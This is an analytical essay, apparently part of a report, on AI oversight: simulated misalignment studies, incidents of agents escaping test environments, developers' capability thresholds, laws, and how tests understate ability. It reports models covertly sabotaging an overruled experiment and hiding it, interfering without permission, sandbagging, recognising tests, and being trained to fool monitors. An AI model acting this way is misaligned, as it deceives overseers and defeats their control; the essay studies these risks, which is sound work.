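The behaviour closest to working against oversight for its own sake appeared in a simulation. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) placed models in a fictional research project at an AI company. In the scenario, the model had objected to an experiment because it thought this would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent, and the project's leader had overruled it and restricted its right to post.

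In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that if it cancelled the job openly, the team would notice and restart it. It then secretly made the experiment ineffective and reported success. When the leader asked direct questions, it admitted what it had done and wrote, "I actively hid my actions to avoid detection".

The model sabotaged its assigned task rather than trying to finish it. It also set out to defeat a decision by the people in charge, which goes further than hiding an act. However, its objection was to one experiment, and it did not resist oversight in general.

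Gemini 3.1 Pro sabotaged the work covertly in 11 of 20 runs. Of the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 acted covertly, in one run. Open interference was much more common. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, blocked or changed the work without permission in 13 of 20 runs, but told the team. A company can correct an agent that interferes openly, but would still be right to worry that it overrules its managers.

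Lynch and colleagues also found that models mislabelled records to influence later decisions and coached people to disclose confidential information. In another case, GPT-5.5 helped a founder conceal a payment from investors. In another run of the same scenario, it warned the investors after the founder had told it to stop taking action.

There are several reasons to give these results less weight than the real incidents:

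- Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures, and developed this one mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Other models might fail in a version designed around them.
- With only 20 runs per model, the true rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro could reasonably be anywhere from about 34 to 74 per cent. A model with no covert sabotage in 20 runs could still have a rate of up to about 16 per cent.
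- Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of the 20 runs. It sabotaged the work covertly in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight, which is too few to show whether suspicion made a difference.

Results also vary greatly between simulations. In Anthropic's recreations of the incidents, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 acted against outsiders or left their test environment roughly 30 per cent of the time. In the Institute's 100 scenarios, the same two models tried to deliver an attack in at most 1 per cent of runs. The studies counted different acts in different situations, so neither figure shows how often the models would act this way in real use.

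While attacking real people, Mythos 5 said that its environment was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has said it is in a simulation.

### Escape or carelessness?

Some people see the incidents as proof that AI systems can escape their limits. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* said the Institute's case exposed "a growing problem of control". Kokotajlo warned senators in September that companies that automate AI research will have swarms hundreds of times larger than the one that attacked Hugging Face, and will rely on AI-written explanations of what those swarms are doing.

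In the Hugging Face incident, the agents got through a barrier that OpenAI had set up to contain them, which refutes the simple claim that AI cannot get out of a test environment. The other main incidents are weaker evidence, because Anthropic's models had internet access by mistake and the Institute had granted internet access on purpose.

Security specialists have tended to blame poor security for the incidents. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos argued that the Hugging Face breach was more a failure of containment than a story about a new kind of attacker, and he drew the same lesson from Anthropic's incidents in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*. In *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (Schneier on Security, 2026), under the heading "Poor security, not a conspiracy", Bruce Schneier rejected the suspicion that companies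 were setting up their models to fail.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argued that Anthropic's models had not decided to break out, because the environment had wrongly told them they were offline and they believed it. It is fair to say that the environment misinformed them, but Anthropic's experiments cast doubt on whether they believed it. Opus 4.7 also recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway.

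The security specialists are probably right about the quickest remedy. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But poor security weakens an inability argument, because a harmful act then requires less ability. OpenAI, Anthropic and the Institute all employ specialists in testing dangerous models, and Järviniemi and colleagues list similar incidents at Meta and Google. An ordinary company should not assume that its barriers are better without checking them.

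The models' narrow aims are more reassuring. None of the investigations found an agent trying to gain lasting power or weaken its developer's oversight for later. But this is evidence about the models' propensities, not their capabilities, and the attempt to deceive the maintainer shows that an agent with a narrow aim can still turn to deception when honest methods fail.

METR's president called for reliable, factual information about what people have observed AI systems doing (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Most of what the public knows about Anthropic's four incidents comes from Anthropic. The company has agreed to let METR investigate them independently, with access to employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents, so METR should be able to look for concealment that Anthropic's own search may have missed.

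## Which capability thresholds exist, and what follows when one is reached?

In 2026, developers learned of their models' break-ins only afterward. A capability threshold is meant to make developers act earlier, when a model becomes able to do serious harm but before it does any.

Most thresholds come from if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to put a stated safeguard in place if its model gains a stated ability. The software company might promise that if its coding agent proves able to get a harmful change past both engineers, no change will go live until a third person has checked it. People who disagree about when AI will become dangerous can still agree on a promise like this. The threshold also marks the limit of the inability argument. Once a model reaches it, the developer can no longer argue that the model lacks the ability and needs some other argument.

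Anthropic (2026) describes its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, as a set of if-then commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar frameworks.

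### The current thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and the other two bear on oversight. One covers sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have wide access to sensitive assets. The other covers AI that automates or greatly speeds up research.

Google DeepMind defined two levels of "instrumental reasoning" in the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework. At level 1, a model has enough stealth and situational awareness that, without extra safeguards, DeepMind cannot rule out that it could seriously undermine human control. At level 2, DeepMind cannot rule this out even when an automatic monitor reads the model's written reasoning. The April 2026 version ties stealth and situational awareness to periodic risk assessments.

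OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It has none for undermining oversight, which OpenAI listed as a subject for research.

xAI, the developer of Grok, set a limit on dishonesty in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. It uses a benchmark called MASK, in which testers establish what a model believes, put it under pressure to say something else, and count how often it lies.

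In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that no developer should cross.

| Framework | Ability | How developers measure it | Number | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, sabotage | Enough autonomy and subterfuge that catastrophic sabotage is plausible | Judgement, from tests of capability and propensity | None | Describe abilities, monitoring and overall risk in regular risk reports |
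| Anthropic, research | Replacing all its researchers, or dramatically speeding up AI progress | Trend in overall capabilities, plus a judgement about the cause | Twice the earlier rate of progress | Log and analyse all critical development work, assess alignment, improve security, publish externally reviewed reports |
| Google DeepMind | Stealth and situational awareness | Tests of both | None in the definition | Level 1: monitor written reasoning. Level 2: safeguards still under research |
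| OpenAI, self-improvement | High: as useful as a mid-career research engineer for every researcher. Critical: fully automated AI research | Tests and the observed pace of progress | Critical: a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | High: strong security. Critical: halt development until adequate safeguards are specified |
| xAI | Lying under pressure | MASK | Below 50 per cent | Do not deploy a model that exceeds the limit |
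| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Several, including deception and self-replication | Tests, read together with the setting and the source of the threat | No single number | Yellow: deploy only with extra controls. Red: suspend development or deployment |

xAI's limit is the easiest to check and probably the least useful. A model that lied in 49 per cent of cases would pass. The score also measures propensity, so a model could become far better at concealment without its score changing at all.

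Anthropic's sabotage threshold bears more directly on whether AI can undermine oversight. Once a system reaches it, Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that the system will not carry out such sabotage. At first this argument may "rely heavily on capability limitations". As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer would have to add code review, monitoring, restrictions on what models can access, and evidence about their propensity for sabotage. Anthropic's own risk reports have roughly followed this progression. Anthropic recommends the strong argument for the whole industry and expects to make one itself, but does not guarantee that it will.

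OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a statement of 18 November 2026, instead attaches safeguards to the stages of a model's development and release. OpenAI's frontier models now train without live internet access, and the company can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It reviews a model before staff may use it and again before release. These safeguards apply regardless of a model's test scores, so they still work if testers have underestimated the model.

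### Why research speed is a threshold

Anthropic treats faster research as a threshold partly because it could make every other dangerous ability arrive sooner, though faster research is not itself a harm and most of its effects would be welcome. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months. If progress doubles in speed, a six-month gap between reports will include what used to be a year of progress, and any claim that a model lacks an ability will go out of date in half the time.

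Oversight also weakens when AI does the research, because models can then tamper with the evidence about their own safety. Anthropic recommends that developers who reach this point consider whether their models have done so. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, which warned investors that the company "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude speeds up its work.

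Research speed is probably easier to measure reliably than stealth. A model can fail a stealth test on purpose, but one model could not easily hide that all of a company's models are improving faster. But research speed is an indirect measure, since a model could double the pace of research and still be very bad at stealth.

Under Anthropic's policy, the company can reach the research threshold in two ways. Its models might be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or progress might accelerate dramatically, which requires all of the following:

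- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models;
- automation could plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling;
- if the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years of normal progress into one year. If models normally became 9 times better in a year, counting both extra computing power and better algorithms, they would have to become 9 × 9 = 81 times better in a year to double that rate.

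This is much more demanding than doubling what each researcher gets done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used a simple model in which better algorithms depend equally on researchers' labour, L, and on computing power for experiments, C:

rate of improvement ∝ √(L × C)

If C does not change, doubling the rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra estimated that algorithms would have to improve two to three times faster for overall progress to double, because growth in the other main input, computing power for training, had not sped up. AI would then have to multiply researchers' labour by about four to nine. Faster progress also uses up the easiest discoveries sooner, so she put the multiple needed today at perhaps ten, and stressed how uncertain this was.

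### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates that this took about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks. The staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its models, and they did not try its unreleased models themselves.

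METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

| Estimate | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
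| Benchmark index, main analysis | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Benchmark index, other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Benchmark index, with models from all developers | 1.4 |

The last figure might mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the METR team was not unanimous, and that an unusually slow period before late 2025 could also make the acceleration look larger than it is.

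METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. AI was mostly helping people do their work. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

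Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR disclosed that it had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason to keep it from competitors, and doing so could even be good for safety, but withholding it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities before METR had reached any conclusion.

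Some of the private evidence changes how Anthropic's earlier statements read. In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private figures. Zinner notes that METR thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold by mid-July, but that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

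### What happened when Anthropic reached the threshold

On 2 November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November it published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it did not consider the model to have met the threshold but called this assessment uncertain. The next day it told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its rate of progress and what it expected of future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

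Zinner points out that both judgements can be true, since one is about a model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Counting expectations also makes sense, because benchmarks show faster progress only after people have done the research behind it, and Anthropic admitted that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until it was over. But an outside evaluator can examine data about past models more easily than a forecast, and Anthropic has not published its forecasts.

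Reaching the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy for this stage includes an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would record all critical development work and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or models. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment assessments and better testing of its safeguards against misuse. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists one part of that testing work, an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons filters, as complete since October.

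Anthropic's policy also requires an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the research threshold. Anthropic based its November decision on future models and had not placed Mythos 5.2 above the threshold, so it is unclear whether this requirement applies yet.

Logging matters more for oversight than the other measures Anthropic plans. If it works, people and monitors will be able to see more of what models do. But nobody can read all of the logs, so AI will have to search them for misbehaviour by AI, and the two may share blind spots.

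### What the law requires

AI laws in the European Union, California and New York mainly require developers to define their own thresholds, publish them and report serious incidents. No law in these jurisdictions sets a level of ability at which a developer must stop.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, treats loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must always consider. The Code defines it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Developers who sign the Code must set measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached, and must not proceed if they find the risk unacceptable. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Code's definition, unlike the one in the *International AI Safety Report*, does not necessarily imply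 that the loss is irreversible.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains their thresholds. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Two kinds of incident concern control:

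- people lose control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Most of the 2026 incidents would probably fall outside both. As far as investigators know, they injured nobody, and the clearest deception targeted an outside software maintainer, not the model's developer.

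New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its amended definitions largely follow California's. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and may have to pay up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Faster reporting would not have helped with the incident that Anthropic took seven months to find, because the delay was in noticing it.

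### Vague words and dangerous combinations

Critics complain that most thresholds are defined by words such as "significantly", "plausible" and "dramatic". In the table, only xAI's limit can be checked by comparing a test score with a number. Anthropic's research threshold includes a number, but it also requires a judgement about what caused the acceleration, and METR's estimates fall both above and below two. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a staff survey.

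Vague wording avoids committing too early to a precise test that might measure the wrong thing, as xAI's test does. Anthropic explains in its policy that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. But vague wording also lets a developer under commercial pressure decide what "plausible" means.

Most frameworks also consider each ability separately, though some abilities are harmless alone and dangerous together. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Mythos 5 made a serious attempt to deceive a maintainer by writing code and sending messages under several names. Many models can do either, and neither skill alone would cross a threshold in the table. DeepMind's levels are a partial exception, because they consider stealth and situational awareness together.

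Adding a threshold for every combination would be impractical, since seven abilities already form 21 pairs and 35 groups of three. Stix and colleagues left combinations and thresholds out of their analysis because they judged that researchers understand too little about how capabilities and propensities contribute to loss of control. They recommend instead managing what people use the system for and where, what resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, and what it has permission to do. Bengio and colleagues list much the same factors.

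For the overnight agent, the company would ask whether billing is a high-stakes use, whether the job requires an internet connection, and whether the agent needs permission to delete anything. It can answer these questions without knowing exactly what the model can do. But after the Hugging Face incident, a company also needs some idea of whether its model could exceed its permissions.

### Rewriting the rules

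Developers often revise their thresholds as their models approach them. Anthropic's changelog makes its revisions unusually easy to follow:

- In October 2024 it replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with a "checkpoint" that led to more testing instead of stricter safeguards. It had concluded that the abilities it first had in mind would not need them.
- In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the people those safeguards had to stop. It argued that few employees could steal a model, and that the main weapons threat involved large numbers of users.
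- In February 2026 it gave up its unconditional promise to keep risks acceptable whatever its rivals did.
- In July 2026 it changed the research threshold so that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if AI was making progress much faster than it would otherwise be.

The February change was the most important. The previous year's policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), described a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It reasoned that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It conceded that this had not yet happened.

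Anthropic replaced the old promise with commitments that depend on its rivals. If it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their safety measures. Neither commitment covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which seems the most likely and most dangerous case.

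In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its model Astra came close to a critical cybersecurity threshold. Two weeks later, OpenAI decided that Astra had met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. The company had also introduced new monitoring, which required about 20 per cent extra computing.

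Developers can have reasons to change a threshold other than avoiding it. They learn more about an ability as models get closer to having it, and they should not keep a bad threshold just because it was written early. Anthropic's July revision made the research threshold harder to reach, yet four months later the company announced that it had reached the threshold. The February revision is more worrying because it both redefined when Anthropic would have to act and weakened what the company had promised to do.

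### Would a company hold back?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, doubts that if-then commitments would stop a company when it mattered. In January 2025 he argued that if very powerful AI arrives within a few years, developers are unlikely to produce safety cases strong enough to show that the risk of catastrophe is very low, and unlikely to hold back without them. A strong case would have to cover both theft of the model and misalignment, which would be extremely difficult in the time available. A company that stopped alone would also expect its rivals to overtake it.

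A year later, Anthropic's February rewrite fits this prediction well. According to Tom's Hardware, the company said in June that it would slow down or pause only if rival laboratories verifiably did the same. Greenblatt's condition that AI advances quickly also looks more likely to hold than it did. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

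But OpenAI and Anthropic paused or delayed training in 2026 without waiting for their rivals. In August OpenAI announced a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

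These pauses show that a company can stop on its own, at least briefly, and survive. They are weaker evidence that it would stop for as long as a safety case required. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continued, and much of the progress presumably did too.

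OpenAI now wants rules that would make stopping easier. In September it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes its later proposal to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each threshold, every developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further, and the first check would be on how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to help decide when a model has reached a threshold. It has not proposed where the first threshold should be or what a developer would have to show to pass it.

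## How large a safety margin does a threshold need?

Suppose the software company sets the danger threshold for its overnight coding agent at tampering that would take a skilled person eight hours to work out. Its testers find that the agent can manage only tampering that would take one hour. This result does not prove that the agent is safe, because the test may have understated what the agent can do, and even an accurate result goes out of date when the company installs a newer model. The gap between one hour and eight has to be wide enough to cover both the test's error and any increase in ability from a newer model.

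### Why a test may understate ability

Testers can often get much better performance from the same model by changing the software around it, called scaffolding. In February 2026, Anthropic measured how much Claude Opus 4.6 could speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy calculation on a computer chip. Anthropic treated a 300-fold speed-up as equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. The model achieved a 427-fold speed-up with new scaffolding, more than double its result with Anthropic's standard setup. Its standard result was therefore below about 214-fold, too low to reach the 300-fold threshold.

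Training can also reveal abilities that better instructions do not. In late 2025, METR reported that a model with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) could learn to fool an automatic monitor if researchers trained it directly against that monitor. Epoch AI estimates that the model behind the monitor was about 25 times as large. A tester who had only given the small model instructions might well have concluded that it could not fool the monitor.

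Most of the tests of covert ability in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its April report on Claude Mythos Preview, did not involve training of this kind. Anthropic's reason was that training a model directly against a monitor could teach it a skill it would not otherwise have, and the tests would then overstate what it could do in real use. Improving the instructions did not significantly raise the model's success at hidden side tasks, and a version of the model that refused fewer harmful requests did slightly worse. These results make it less likely that the model has much more covert ability than the tests showed, but Anthropic accepted that they could not rule this out.

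A model might also hold back on purpose. Anthropic found one clear example of this sandbagging in Mythos Preview. In a test of AI research, the model had several submissions with unfairly high scores and chose a lower-scoring one to look less suspicious. It wasn't concealing a dangerous skill, but the testers still recorded a lower score than the model could have obtained.

The older and generally weaker Opus 4.6 beat Mythos Preview on two tests, keeping a password secret and taking an action only very rarely. Anthropic thought sandbagging was an unlikely explanation. To sandbag convincingly across all the tests, Mythos Preview would have had to do a little better than earlier models on some of them, but not suspiciously better, and reviewers found no sign of such a plan in its written reasoning. This argument is reasonable for now, but it will weaken if models become able to work out such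 plans without writing them down, which is one of the abilities the tests are supposed to measure.

More attempts do not help against sandbagging, because a model that fails on purpose can fail every time. They do help when a model fails through bad luck, since a hundred more runs will probably reveal the ability.

### When the model knows it is a test

A model can sandbag selectively only if it suspects that it is being tested. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being tested or graded, and did not always put this into words. This makes some of the more reassuring figures harder to interpret. For example, Järviniemi and colleagues saw Mythos 5 consider that it might be in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs, but that figure excludes any suspicion it did not write down.

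Researchers can partly overcome this problem by looking inside the model. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic identified internal signals associated with recognising a test, suppressed them, and ran its behavioural tests again. Suppressing the signals made the model modestly more willing to follow harmful instructions and help with misuse, but had little effect on deception or power-seeking.

If the model had behaved well only because it recognised the test, we would expect a bigger change. But Anthropic had no direct evidence that the method would expose such a model, and it did not use the method in its most realistic audits. It relied mainly on records of its own staff using the model. These records avoid the problem because the work is real, but they contain fewer of the strange and extreme situations that a test can create.

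By August, Anthropic held that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its assessments. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, replied that it undermines them far more if the model is dangerously misaligned. This seems right, and it applies to tests of ability too. A well-behaved model that recognises a test has no reason to change its score. But the company needs to know how a dangerous model would score, and such a model has the most to gain from recognising the test.

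### Tests that are too easy, or too different

A test is saturated when models solve nearly everything in it. A saturated test can show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but not how much more. Anthropic reported in February that Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the company's automated tests of autonomy. The company therefore relied instead on the staff survey that METR criticised, in which none of the 16 participants believed that better tools could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

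Although the sixteen people agreed, Anthropic's staff gave estimates of how much the model raised their productivity that ranged from 30 to 700 per cent. Anthropic conceded that "the margin to the threshold is unclear". By the summer, the best of the company's task-based tests of automated research had also become saturated, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Even a test on which models score well below the maximum may not resemble the real danger closely enough. None of the tests in Anthropic's April report reproduced the tasks involved in the routes to harm it describes, such as quietly undermining safety research. Some of the differences probably made the tests too hard. For example, the testers put the secret that the model had to keep in its instructions, and a model may be more likely to mention such a secret than a goal it acquired in training. Other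 differences made the tests too easy. In the test of very rare actions, the model could reason openly about when to act, but a real saboteur would have to hide that reasoning.

Results can carry over poorly even between similar tests of hidden side tasks. In one experiment, Anthropic told Mythos Preview to attempt a hidden side task only when it was confident of finishing unnoticed. With the best version of this instruction, the model attempted just one of the tasks in SHADE-Arena and succeeded unnoticed in about 35 per cent of its attempts, much more often than usual. The same instruction lowered its success rate on a second, similar test that Anthropic considers closer to its own use of the model. The company therefore cannot assume that a result from one of these tests carries over to a billing system.

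### When the next model is much better

The last source of error arises after the test, because a developer's next model may be much more capable than the one it measured. The next model is usually only somewhat better, but the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger. *Over eight months of progress in two* converted the models' scores on an index of benchmarks into time horizons and found about 2.86 doublings in the two months between them. That would take the horizon from 12 hours to 12 × 2^2.86, or about 87 hours.

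The 87-hour figure is a conversion, not a measurement, and was probably much too high. In November, METR reported horizons of only about 40 hours for the strongest models. But Anthropic agreed that the gap between the two models was larger than the gaps between its earlier releases. A developer can reduce the danger by testing each new model before anyone relies on it, if the developer is willing to hold the model back when the result is bad.

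### Calculating an expiry date

If a company can put numbers on these errors, it can calculate roughly how long its inability argument will last. The calculation needs four inputs:

- T, the level of ability that would be dangerous;
- M, the level the testers measured;
- e, the factor by which the test may understate ability;
- D, the time that the ability takes to double.

The model's real ability may be as high as M × e today. If it doubles every D months, it will be M × e × 2^(t/D) after t months. Setting this equal to T and solving for t gives:

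time left = D × log₂(T / (M × e))

The logarithm counts how many doublings remain before the ability becomes dangerous, and D converts them into months.

Suppose that for the overnight agent, T is 8 hours, M is 1 hour, e is 2 and D is 4 months. The agent may already be able to do 2 hours of work, which can double twice before it reaches 8 hours, so the company has 4 × log₂(8/2) = 8 months. If e is 4 instead, the agent may already be able to do 4 hours of work, which leaves one doubling, or 4 months.

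Suppose also that the company needs six months to build better safeguards, say by hiring a third reviewer and writing a monitor that can block a change before it goes live. If e is 2, the company can finish with two months to spare. If e is 4, the agent may become dangerous two months before the safeguards are ready, even though the test result is the same.

| Change to the invented example | Time left | Compared with a six-month delay |
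|---|---|---|
| None (T = 8 hours, M = 1 hour, e = 2, D = 4 months) | 8 months | 2 months to spare |
| e is 4 | 4 months | 2 months too late |
| T is 4 hours | 4 months | 2 months too late |
| M is really 2.3 hours | 3.2 months | 2.8 months too late |
| D is 3 months | 6 months | Just in time |
| D is 2 months | 4 months | 2 months too late |

Doubling e, doubling M or halving T shortens the time left by one doubling time, however far the agent is from the threshold. Halving D halves the time left. In this example, two doublings remain, so a factor-of-two error in any input shortens the time left by four months. When more than two doublings remain, an error in D removes more time than an error in any other input, and when fewer remain, it removes less. As a model approaches the threshold, the company should therefore worry less about the trend and more about the quality of its tests.

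In practice, some inputs are more uncertain than others. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January revision of its tests, illustrates this for the ordinary time horizon. With the older set of tasks, the upper end of METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central figure, and the new tasks reduced this to 2.3 times. The doubling time changed much less, from 165 days to 131, a difference of about two months over two doublings. In the invented example, the agent would reach the threshold almost five months sooner if its true time horizon were 2.3 times the measured value, and would already have passed it if the true value were 4.4 times as high. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest, so these ranges may not cover all of the error.

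Forecasts of the trend can also be wrong. In January, Cotra gave 15 to 40 hours as the likely range for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026, with a 20 per cent chance of a lower figure and a 20 per cent chance of a higher one. METR's November figure was already at the top of that range. T is even less certain, because nobody has measured it for most ways of undermining oversight.

### From an expiry date to a margin

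The same formula shows how large the margin has to be. If the company needs L months to build its safeguards, it has to start while the ratio of T to M is still at least:

T / M = e × 2^(L/D)

If the delay is six months and the doubling time is four months, the length of task the agent can manage grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, during the delay. If e is 2, the dangerous level must be at least 5.7 times the measured one, so the company should start work when the agent can manage tasks of about 85 minutes. If e is 4, the factor is 11.3 and the company should start at about 42 minutes. The agent can already manage hour-long tasks, so in that case the company would be late.

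L should also include the time between tests and the time before anyone acts on the results. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic's August report covered events only up to 15 July. If the company tests its agent every three months, it may not discover a change until three months after it happened. Adding these three months to the six-month delay raises the required margin from 5.7 to about 9.5.

None of these margins would cover a jump like the one estimated for Mythos Preview. Growth by a factor of 2^2.86, or about 7.3, would take an agent whose real ability might be 2 hours to more than 14 hours in one release, well past the 8-hour threshold. To cover both that jump and a test that understates ability by half, the company would need a margin of about 15, before allowing any time to build safeguards, and few useful agents would score that far below the threshold. A company that wants to use capable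 models will probably do better to have its safeguards ready before the next model arrives than to wait for a test result before starting on them.

### Which ability should the company measure?

The formula requires an ability that is measurable on a scale without a ceiling, grows at a fairly steady rate, and bears on undermining oversight. The ordinary time horizon meets the first two conditions reasonably well, but it mostly measures software work done openly, so a model could score very high and still be very bad at hiding anything.

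Tests of hidden side tasks measure the danger more directly, but their results are percentages, which cannot keep doubling. It is also hard to say which percentage is too high. When Opus 4.6 succeeded at 18 per cent of the hidden tasks in SHADE-Arena, Anthropic wrote that the test lacked any basis for "a crisply defined threshold for concern". Anthropic later found that the experiment behind the 18 per cent figure was flawed.

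A better candidate may be the time horizon of a model that is not allowed to write out its reasoning. Testers give the model maths problems and make it answer each one at once. They estimate how long each problem would take a person, then fit the same kind of curve that METR uses. The time horizon is how long a person would need for problems that the model solves half the time.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported a horizon of about 2.4 minutes for both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. When the testers repeated each problem five times in the instructions, the horizon rose to about 3.3 minutes. The repeats add no information, but they let the model do more computation before it answers. Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who developed the measure, found in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that even meaningless text, such as a row of numbers, raised Opus 4.5's score on a set of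 maths problems from 45 to 51 per cent. So this measure also depends on elicitation. Repeating the problem is enough to lengthen the horizon by a factor of 1.4, so e must be at least 1.4 for anyone who tested without repeats.

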